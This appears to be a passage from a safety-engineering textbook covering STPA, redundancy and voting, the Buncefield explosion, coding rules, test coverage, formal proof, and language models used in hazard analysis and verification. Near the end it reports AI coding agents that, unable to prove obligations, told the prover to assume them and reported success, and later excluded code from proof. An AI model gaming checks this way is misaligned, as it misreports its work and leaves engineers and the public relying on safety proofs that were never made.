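STPA calls each of these an *unsafe control action*. The fault tree for the truck covered only the missing or ineffective brake command.

Finally, the team writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. For example, the program could release the brake too soon because the truck's scanner sweeps the aisle only at ankle height. A worker steps into the aisle, and the truck stops. The worker then climbs onto the lowest shelf to reach a box and leans back over the aisle. The scanner no longer detects the worker, so the program releases the brake and the truck drives into the worker's back.

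The supervisor can cause the same accident. If 20 trucks each stop for 2,500 people a year, a stop appears on the screen about every five minutes, and loose plastic wrapping causes many more. The screen shows "obstacle" for all of them. After a few weeks the supervisor presses "resume" with little thought, as the operator in Tyler did with the Therac-25. If "resume" makes the truck ignore whatever is in front of it, the supervisor will sooner or later restart a truck with a person in its path.

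In a third scenario, the fire alarm stops all the trucks, one of them in the doorway of a fire exit.

These scenarios lead to three new requirements:

1. After stopping for a person, the truck must stay still until sensors covering the full height of the aisle show that it is clear.
2. The "resume" command must never switch off the detection of people, and the screen must show the supervisor a live picture of what stopped the truck.
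3. If the fire alarm sounds while a truck is in an exit doorway, the truck must drive clear before it stops, unless a person is in the way.

The fault tree would have missed all three scenarios because its top event was "the truck fails to stop for a person", and in each scenario the truck stops. Analysts could draw another tree for each accident, but they would have to think of the accident first.

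Such gaps can be more dangerous than hardware failures. If one encounter in 1,000 ended with the truck moving off while the worker was on the shelf, this would happen two or three times a year with each truck, but the designers worked to limit hardware failures to one failed stop in a thousand years.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they mention, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, along with many others, and took much less time and money. In some of these comparisons, they say, the analysts did not know that the system they were studying had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause.

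A blind trial is a good test because the accident provides a correct answer that nobody involved in the analysis could have chosen. But the handbook does not report how many such trials there were, who took part or how often STPA missed the cause, and instead refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops. This makes the claim hard to assess, particularly because it comes from the people who developed and teach the method.

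In 2014, Leveson and four colleagues published a case study in which they applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of ARP 4761, the aviation industry's recommended process, which includes both FMEA and fault trees. With STPA they found hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, crews and operations. The study covers only one example, and because experts in STPA did the analysis, it does not show how well a company's own engineers would do with the method.

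Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested that more directly, although with students. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system, so that every method met every system once. The students had two hours of training in a method and then two hours to produce a list of software safety requirements. On average, the results were:

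| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA showed statistically significant differences from the other two methods in requirements found and time taken. The students did not find any of the methods significantly easier to use or understand.

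The result on time contradicts the handbook, at least for beginners, who took 23 per cent longer with STPA than with FMEA. They also found about 36 per cent more requirements with STPA, which is slightly more per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

The percentages in the table's first row are each method's share of all the requirements that the groups reported. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure "recall", which normally means the share of the true answers that a method finds, but nobody had a list of true answers here. The three percentages add up to 100, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or duplicates were counted separately. A group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into three.

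The experiment also did not measure whether the requirements were important or correct. Ten requirements about warning lights would count for more than one that kept the train doors shut between stations. The students had little experience of safety analysis, whereas many professionals have used FMEA for years and might do far better with it. Nine group results are very few, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner were not neutral about STPA, because they had developed software for it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA prompts beginners to consider more kinds of software problem than a fault tree does. STPA's lead over FMEA on that measure is much smaller, at 70 per cent against 63.

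### Effort, probabilities and completeness

Even admirers of STPA find it tedious. The truck's small control structure has seven commands, so the team must consider 28 combinations before it writes any scenarios. Leveson and Thomas reply that a team can start STPA before a detailed design exists and so avoid expensive changes later. That is plausible, but the Stuttgart experiment ended with the list of requirements, so it could not test this claim.

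A harder objection is that STPA produces no probabilities. The truck's designers cannot use it to show that the truck meets its target failure rate, and it gives them no figure for deciding whether to spend money first on the shelf or the fire exit. Leveson and Thomas doubt probabilities for human operators as well as for software, and they also distrust some figures for hardware. One manufacturer calculated that its lithium-ion aircraft batteries would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two of them malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

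The reply justifies doing STPA, but not dropping the hardware calculations. A warehouse that records how often workers climb on shelves can even estimate the probability that one will. The truck's designers need the fault tree to analyze the worn brake and STPA to analyze the case of the worker on the shelf.

STPA produces a record that a reviewer can check. The table of commands shows whether the team considered all four kinds of unsafe control action for each command, which is impossible to check after an unstructured discussion. The handbook also says that STPA will include all potential causes of a loss, but nobody can prove that. The table is only as complete as the diagram it is based on. A team that forgot to draw the fire alarm would still have missed the blocked exit after filling in every row.

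### Language models as analysts

Much of the work in a hazard analysis is filling in tables, and engineers have begun to use language models for it. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced free software for this in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers and reported high accuracy. This kind of comparison can show that a model reproduces what engineers wrote, but it is less informative about hazards the engineers missed.

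The largest comparison of language models with experts covers the car industry's method of rating hazards rather than STPA. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. Certified safety engineers had described each hazard and rated its severity, exposure and controllability to arrive at an ASIL. Two engineers then reviewed every case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the entries. Nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to produce the same descriptions and ratings for 1,000 of the cases, with three solved examples.

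Most of the models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming who was in danger, but the best score for describing how the accident would unfold in the given situation was 0.20. Another language model did this marking, but its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 answers.

Typically a model identified the fault and the collision but left out the circumstances. In one case the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 m ahead. The model put the car on a straight road and left out the distance. Marking it down for the missing slope may be a little harsh, since the scenario that Wu and colleagues print with this example does not include a slope either. Leaving out the distance is a real mistake, because the distance determines whether the driver has time to brake.

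The ratings were worse. GPT-5.5 chose the same integrity level as the engineers in 42 per cent of cases. On a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, it scored 0.26 out of 1, the highest of any model. A few simple rules based on speed, distance and road type scored 0.17, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

The models had the most trouble rating controllability. In one case a pedestrian was crossing 33 m ahead of a car that was already slowing down from 40 km/h. The engineers thought that almost any driver could avoid the accident and arrived at ASIL B. The model rated the accident as very hard to avoid and arrived at ASIL D. Rating a hazard too high would only waste money, but rating it too low is dangerous. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step before answering, the models assigned 41 per cent of the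 hazards that needed an integrity level to ordinary quality management, up from 15 per cent.

These scores are for particular models on one type of malfunction, and newer models may do better. But part of the difficulty will remain, because controllability depends on how drivers behave, and Boeing's engineers also misjudged how pilots would react.

Other researchers have concentrated on checking what the models write. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, list some familiar failures of language models in safety work. A model may cite a standard that does not exist, write a requirement too vague to test or give a confident answer with no second opinion. Their STPA software addresses these in several ways:

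- It creates an empty slot for every controller, command and kind of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it does not apply.
- It flags words such as "adequate" and "timely" in requirements and checks the names of standards against a list.
- It can run several models on the same system and show the engineer where they disagree.
- It logs every request and blocks the final report until the errors are gone or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them.

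Tetteh and colleagues also gave the models 21 rules, such as not inventing standards. They tested the rules with 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers and scored each answer from 0 to 2 for safety. With the rules, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

Even with the same rules and slots, the models listed very different numbers of unsafe control actions. For an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer list could contain many more real hazards or many more trivial ones. Tetteh and colleagues could not tell which because they had no analyses by human experts for comparison.

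Comparing the models is also awkward. Their software originally matched items by their labels, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. A later version compared the words, but it still found far fewer matches than a comparison by meaning, with a gap of 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of item. An engineer who relied on the word comparison would spend much of their time investigating differences that are only in wording.

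In one run, the model DeepSeek-V3 stopped partway through eight answers, and the software recorded those slots as "not applicable". The log shows that the answers were incomplete, but a reviewer who reads only the table could easily conclude that someone had looked for a hazard and found none.

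## Redundancy and independent layers of protection

Engineers deal with a hazard in a fixed order of preference. They remove it by design if they can. If they cannot, they add safeguards that act when something goes wrong, and they use warnings and training for the remaining risk. The warehouse could remove the hazard of the driverless truck by running it only at night, when the building is empty. If it has to run during the day, the scanner and the brake are the safeguards. Painted lines and a safety course come last because they help only if people pay attention to them every day.

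A hazard can return if only usual operating practice prevents it. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) mentions tanks that cannot normally overflow because a typical delivery is smaller than the space left in them. Deliveries may grow when the business changes, and by then everyone may have forgotten that the safety analysis relied on small ones.

### Stopping or carrying on

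Safeguards are easier to design for a machine that can safely stop. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a railway system around Gothenburg in which two separately written programs control the signals. If the programs disagree, the signals turn red, so the trains stop without anyone having to work out which program is wrong.

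An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, but it can disconnect a system the crew can do without. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give the wing more lift at low speed. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land using backup procedures. Two channels are not enough for a function the crew cannot do without, because if they disagreed, the aircraft would have to follow one without knowing which was right. With a third channel, it can follow the majority.

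### Voting

Suppose a chemical plant has a system that shuts it down when pressure gets dangerously high. The system has two or more channels, each with its own sensor, controller and valve. In a *one-of-two* arrangement, either channel can shut down the plant. In a *two-of-three* arrangement, at least two of the three channels have to signal a shutdown.

Each channel has a dangerous latent failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The chance that it has failed is zero just after a test and rises to 8.8 × 10⁻³ just before the next one. High pressure could occur at any time of year, so we use the average chance, which is half the maximum, or 4.4 × 10⁻³. A single channel would therefore fail in about one in 230 emergencies.

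With two channels, protection fails only if both have failed. After *t* hours the chance of this is (10⁻⁶ × *t*)², and its average over the year is a third of its final value. The average is therefore (8.8 × 10⁻³)² ÷ 3 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, so protection fails in one emergency in 39,000. Squaring the single-channel average of 4.4 × 10⁻³ gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low because staff test both channels on the same day, so both are least reliable at the same time of year.

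Channels can also shut down the plant for no reason. The last column of this table assumes that each channel gives a false signal once in ten years, independently of the others, and that staff repair it within a day:

| Arrangement | Chance of failing on demand, independent channels | The same with 10% common-cause failures | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | Once in 10 years |
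| One of two | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Once in 5 years |
| Two of three | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Once in 6,000 years |

Two-of-three voting is a little worse at catching emergencies than one-of-two, but it almost eliminates false shutdowns. This also matters for safety, because operators who have experienced many false shutdowns may be tempted to switch the system off.

### Common causes

The third column of the table is the realistic one because it includes failures that disable both channels, such as those caused by a bad batch of seals, a frozen pipe or a technician who miscalibrates both sensors. Analysts usually assume that a fixed share of each channel's failures, called the beta factor, affects all channels at once. With a beta factor of 10 per cent, shared failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and contribute 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability of failure on demand. Independent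 failures add only 0.2 × 10⁻⁴.

The pair is therefore 18 times as likely to fail on demand as calculated for independent channels, which moves it from SIL 4 to SIL 3. Adding a third identical channel that could also shut down the plant on its own would barely help, because the shared failures would disable it too. Testing twice a year would halve the pair's probability of failure on demand.

Engineers long relied on expert judgement to set the beta factor. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to find how often failures shared a cause. They proposed beta factors of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in a standard industry handbook. At 20 per cent, the two channels in the example would be only about five times better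 than one. An average is a poor guide to any one plant, because the installations differed widely and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Two copies of a program fail on the same inputs, so copying software gives no protection against errors in the program. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the program separately from one specification, and the machine follows the majority of their outputs. Supporters hoped the versions would fail independently, and some argued that each version would then need less testing.

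Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

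The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of the inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier project.

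Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method, and several of his former students objected that the students in the experiment had followed too casual a development process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested their own programs for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested 20 other programs and had found dependence too. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

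Voting can still help when failures are dependent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that in the Knight and Leveson data, a two-of-three vote failed on average 19 times less often than a single program. If the failures had been independent, it would have failed about 600 times less often. In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor faults the experimenters simulated. Better programs tended to gain more from voting in the Knight and Leveson data and less in the NASA data. A designer therefore cannot predict the benefit, which makes it hard to claim any particular failure rate for a system that uses voting.

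Language models have made extra versions easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same circle.

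Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But one bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been 173, so most of the benefit came from outvoting that program. Better testing might have caught it for less money.

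In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that twelve language models, most of them small or old by now, wrote for 224 programming problems. A vote among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and only 27 per cent when one model had written all three. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made little difference. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values. This is a safety problem because a backup has to work in rare conditions, which testers are most likely to miss.

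### Buncefield

Physically separate devices can also fail together if the same people neglect them, as happened at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. The official account, *Buncefield*, is by the Competent Authority, through which the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency jointly regulate such sites.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge displayed the petrol level in the control room and triggered alarms at three successively higher levels. A separate switch, set above the highest alarm level, should have closed the pipeline valves if the petrol reached it.

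The gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. All three alarms depended on it, so none sounded. The switch did not work either, and at 5.37 petrol began to spill from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour cloud grew to about 360 m across. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the neighbouring industrial estate would have been much busier on a weekday.

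The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. By comparison, HSE now lets analysts assume, at best, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about eleven years) for an ordinary control system. Supervisors often freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They did not record the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

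The switch had a lever for testing. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and lowering it disabled the switch. The lower position was useful only on tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. A padlock had to hold the lever in the middle position between tests, but the manufacturer did not explain this to the installers, who thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without it, the lever could drop by itself, or a technician could leave it down after a test. The calculation for the chemical plant assumes that every test leaves the channel in working order, but at Buncefield a test could leave the switch disabled.

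The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the middle. This change follows the order of preference, since the pin removes a hazard that the padlock controlled only if everyone understood it.

The gauge and the switch had no common parts, but the same contractor maintained both, under the same management, which did not follow up faults. The neighbouring Tank 911 had operated for at least nine months without a working switch. The Competent Authority found that each device's weakness made the staff depend more on the other, and no manager looked at the two together.

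The site's last barriers were bunds, concrete walls around the tanks. The fire that made them necessary also destroyed the sealant in their joints, and expanding hot pipes probably broke some walls. Fuel, water and firefighting foam ran off the site into drains and soakaways that the operators had not identified. Benzene, xylene and PFOS, a chemical in the foam, seeped through the soil into the chalk below, which supplies drinking water. The contamination near the site did not affect the water supply, but it could in the long term. Five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

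### People as safeguards

After Buncefield, HSE set out when an analyst may count something as a layer of protection. The layer must be able to prevent the accident without help from another layer, and it must be independent of the other layers and of the initiating event. Someone must also be able to check that it still works. An alarm alone does not qualify, because somebody has to hear it and decide what to do, and a valve or pump has to respond in time.

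If the alarm comes through the ordinary control system, HSE lets the analyst divide the risk by at most 10. This assumes that the alarm, the operator and the valve together fail at least one time in ten. Suppose a tank's level control fails once in 11 years, and each failure would cause an overflow if nothing else prevented it. An operator who responds to an alarm reduces overflows to one in 110 years, and adding an automatic switch that fails one time in 50 reduces them to one in 5,500 years. If the alarm takes its reading from the gauge that failed, the analyst can't count the operator's response, and the figure is one in 550 years.

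The analyst also has to consider who will respond to an alarm, because a person who has just forgotten to stop a delivery may not be the right one to rely on when it sounds. The Buncefield supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, and could see the full status of only one tank at a time. Their screen had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several of them did not know this. HSE now expects large petrol tanks to have overfill protection that works without an operator.

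People are an even weaker safeguard when they seldom have to intervene. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which cars using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. BlueCruise steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road. CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away.

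The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the car's navigation screen, according to the findings that Collision Repair Mag quotes. The Philadelphia driver was also drunk and speeding, so that crash is weaker evidence about attention. Ford's cars monitor whether drivers are watching the road, but the NTSB found the monitoring ineffective against distraction in both cases and has called for improvements.

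The two crashes illustrate why a driver and an automated system are not independent layers, although they cannot show how often drivers stop watching. The better the system works, the more tempting it is to look away, and the driver may still be looking away when the system fails. Suppose a system misses one obstacle in 10,000 and an attentive driver would miss one in 100. Multiplying the two gives one collision per million obstacles. But if the driver looks away a quarter of the time and misses every obstacle during that time, the rate is about one in 39,000.

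### Attacks on safeguards

All these calculations assume that failures are accidental, but some are deliberate. In 2017, intruders tampered with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers shut down a plant when its ordinary controls can no longer keep it within safe limits.

An attacker with access to both the ordinary controls and the safety system could disable the shutdown and then create the dangerous condition. Because the two failures would be coordinated, multiplying their probabilities would not give the probability of both happening. Extra channels with the same software add little protection, because an attack that works on one is likely to work on all of them. Yearly tests also help little, because a shutdown disabled just after one test could go unnoticed until the next.

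Designers therefore have to look for shared access as well as shared parts. A network, password or maintenance laptop that reaches both systems can cause both to fail together. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change the gauge's alarm settings, although the Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the accident. A spring-loaded relief valve has no settings that anyone can change over a network, so it can still release pressure even if an intruder controls every computer on the site.

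## Writing and checking conventional control software

Backup channels and relief valves limit the damage a bad program can do, but engineers still have to write the program and check it. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, find the same "4+1" principles behind the many software safety standards:

| Principle | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety requirements address every way the software could contribute to a hazard | Hazard analysis, with each requirement traced to a hazard |
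| 2. More detailed requirements preserve the intent of the original ones | Recorded reasons for each requirement, and reviews at every level of detail |
| 3. The software satisfies its requirements | Tests, reviews, analysis and sometimes proof |
| 4. The team finds and mitigates hazardous behaviour that the design or the code introduces | Failure analysis of the design, coding rules and static analysis |
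| 4+1. Confidence is in proportion to the software's contribution to risk | Stronger and more independent evidence at higher integrity levels |

All of them assume that engineers can trace behaviour from a written requirement into the code, which is much harder with a learned component.

Software requirements can easily fail to capture what the designers intended. Like the Tupolev that overran the runway in Moscow, an Airbus A320 must keep its thrust reversers shut in the air. The same is true of its spoilers, the panels on the wing that help it slow down. Under the software requirements, the spoilers could open only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could open only if both gears carried that weight. In Warsaw in 1993, a Lufthansa A320 touched down banked to the right on a very wet runway. Only one landing gear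 carried weight, and its wheels slid on the water without reaching 72 knots, so the software kept the spoilers and reversers shut, as its requirements specified. The aircraft ran off the runway, and two of the 70 people on board died.

A design can also create a hazard that no requirement mentions. An accelerometer on a Boeing 777 failed in 2001, and the software correctly switched to a backup. After a restart, the software no longer treated the first accelerometer as faulty. When the backup failed near Perth in 2005, the software went back to the broken one, and the pilot had to disconnect the autopilot to return safely. Hawkins and colleagues find that analysis of hazards introduced by the software design is the least developed part of the standards. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the aviation standard DO-178C treat hazard analysis as a system-level task and do not explicitly require another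 analysis as the software is developed.

### Coding rules, static analysis and timing

Most control software is written in C, which allows many risky constructs that the MISRA C guidelines restrict. Developers must follow the mandatory rules without exception and justify any departure from the required ones, while the advisory rules are recommendations. One required rule is to put braces around the commands that depend on an "if". Suppose the warehouse truck's program has the line "if the aisle is clear, release the brake", and a programmer adds "start the motor" underneath. Without braces, the motor starts whether or not the aisle is clear.

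*Static analysis* tools examine a program without running it. Some look for known bad patterns, and others calculate the range of values each variable could have. If the truck's speed can be anything from 0 to 2 m/s and the program divides by it, the tool warns of a division by zero. Such tools can cover every input, but they raise false alarms about combinations of values that never occur.

Companies often also need their own rules. Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues drew up 17 for the truck maker Scania (*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, 2026). For instance, a module may call only functions on its approved list and may not read a stored variable before giving it a value.

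A correct command can still arrive too late. Scania's control computers call each module every 10 milliseconds, so engineers need to know the longest time a program could take, not the average. Suppose the warehouse truck's program needs 3 ms plus 0.05 ms for every object the scanner reports. With 20 objects, it takes 4 ms. If loose plastic wrapping makes the scanner report 200 objects, the program takes 13 ms and misses a 10 ms deadline. Processing only the nearest 100 objects would limit the running time to 8 ms.

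A program's maximum running time is hard to find because it depends on the processor as well as the code. NASA flew monitoring software on drones after a tool had proved the generated C code correct. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the evidence for the software's time and memory limits came from randomised tests and measurements, which can miss a rare slow case.

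### Structural coverage

Testers also measure how much of the program their tests exercise. For software whose failure could have major consequences, DO-178C calls for tests that run every statement. At the next level up, the tests must also make every decision come out both true and false. For software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, the standard adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

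Suppose the truck must stop if there is an object ahead (A) and the truck is moving forwards (B), or if someone presses the emergency button (C). In logical form, this is "(A and B) or C". Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: object ahead | B: moving forwards | C: button pressed | Truck should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
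| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition affects it. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions, and ten conditions need 11 tests instead of 1,024. This minimum applies when each condition appears only once in the decision. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) reports that this is true of 99.7 per cent of decisions in large avionics systems.

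Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)". The emergency button now works only when there is an object ahead, but the program still passes all four tests, and the tests still achieve full MC/DC. A different fourth test, in which someone presses the button while the truck moves forwards in an empty aisle, would have achieved the same coverage and revealed the mistake. With three conditions, it is easy to run all eight combinations. NASA's software engineering handbook uses MC/DC when running every combination is impractical, and advises rewriting the requirement to avoid combined conditions if possible.

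Full coverage also leaves other mistakes undetected. If the program brakes for objects within 2 m when it should brake within 3 m, tests at 1 m and 10 m will pass. Coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement, because it measures only the code that exists. It would also be unlikely to reveal the stop command lost to a battery alarm.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every input. The engineer writes a *contract* for each function, which lists what must be true before the function runs and what it guarantees afterwards. Amilon and colleagues give the example of a function that raises or lowers a timer by one and keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. Its contract requires both limits to lie within the range of numbers the computer can store, so that adding one cannot cause an overflow like the one in the Therac-25 at Yakima. The function guarantees the correct new value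 and changes no other data. A tool converts the code and the contract into logical statements, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove them all.

Amilon and colleagues did this for two modules from Scania's trucks. One warns the driver when the steering fluid is low, and the other blocks the gearbox valves when a gear change could make an electric vehicle's motor spin too fast. The solver proved all 80 obligations for the first module and all 86 for the second, using less than 15 seconds of computing time per module.

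Preparing each module took a verification engineer about two weeks. The steering-fluid module has 88 lines of C and needed 271 lines of contracts. Its written requirements were so poor that Amilon and colleagues had to consult the existing program to resolve ambiguities. This is risky because a contract based on the program can copy the program's mistakes.

A proof that the truck stops in time has to include the truck's motion as well as the program that sends the brake command. Engineers call the combination a *hybrid system* because the program acts in separate steps while the truck moves continuously.

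Let *d* be the distance to a person, *v* the truck's speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes act and *b* the deceleration. The truck can stop in time if

*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*)

With the truck's figures, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.5 + 4/2 = 3 m. The proof has to show that the condition holds at the start and that neither the program nor the truck's motion can violate it before braking begins. If the program checks the distance every 10 ms, the truck can travel another 2 cm between checks. A program that waits until the distance falls to 3 m may therefore brake too late, so the proof fails. It succeeds if the program brakes at 3.02 m.

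*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to a system that the FAA was developing for airliners. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It takes its advice from a table with more than 38 million points, too many to prove safe one by one. For each type of advice, the researchers instead identified the positions and speeds from which a pilot who followed it would provably stay at least 500 feet away horizontally or 100 feet vertically. They then checked the table against these results and reported the mismatches to the developers. Some mismatches were not dangerous, because ACAS X would have corrected the advice a few seconds later.

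The proof assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who responds within five seconds and another aircraft that flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) extended the proof to aircraft that change course or climb rate within set limits. Some limits are necessary because no advice can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

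The truck's proof depends on assumptions too. It assumes that the brakes are not worn and that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1 m/s covers 2.5 m in the 2.5 seconds the truck takes to stop. If either assumption is wrong, the truck can hit the person even though the mathematics is correct.

### Code and proofs written by AI

Early language models wrote unreliable C. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) describes a study in which a verification tool found at least one safety violation in most of 112,000 programs written by seven models. Newer models do better, and they can also write the proofs, which used to take the most work.

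Amilon and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o to write the two Scania modules from their requirements. For the gearbox module, both models produced code that the solver proved correct. Claude's version also passed the MISRA check. The Scania engineers' own code had failed that check, probably because the company uses an adapted set of rules. For the steering-fluid module, the solver ran out of time on every AI-written version, so none of them could be counted as verified, though they may still be correct. The experiment was small, and both models are now old.

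Larger projects come from security and operating systems. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents at the German company secunet wrote encryption and network software in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. SPARK's proof tool proved about 44,000 obligations for the agents' code. One encryption module took roughly six hours of supervision, while a similar one took a junior developer about six weeks. This is a single comparison. Most of the software was proved only to be free of errors such as overflows.

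The agents also made mistakes that the proofs could not catch. In one program they swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every obligation passed because no contract specified the order of the fields, and the mistake appeared only when the program exchanged messages with an independent program. In another case an agent could not prove some obligations, so it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this in the instructions, agents excluded code from the proof in many places.

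Automatic checks can block some of these tricks. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a program rejects any proof that leaves a step unproved or silently drops a statement, and the agent gets up to thirty attempts. Under these checks, the agent proved all 217 targeted statements about the safety of the standard libraries of Rust, another programming language.

AI agents can now formally verify a complete operating system kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude to verify xv6, a small teaching system with 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof, about 240 per line of code. It found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard processor model the proof relies on. Whenever the researchers changed the code, an agent repaired the proofs within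 several hours.

The proof covers the machine code, so a compiler error cannot invalidate it. Most proofs, including Philipp's, cover only the source code and trust the compiler. Agents can also help to verify compilers. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude prove one stage of a compiler correct in about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a similar stage, although Claude had their proof to work from.

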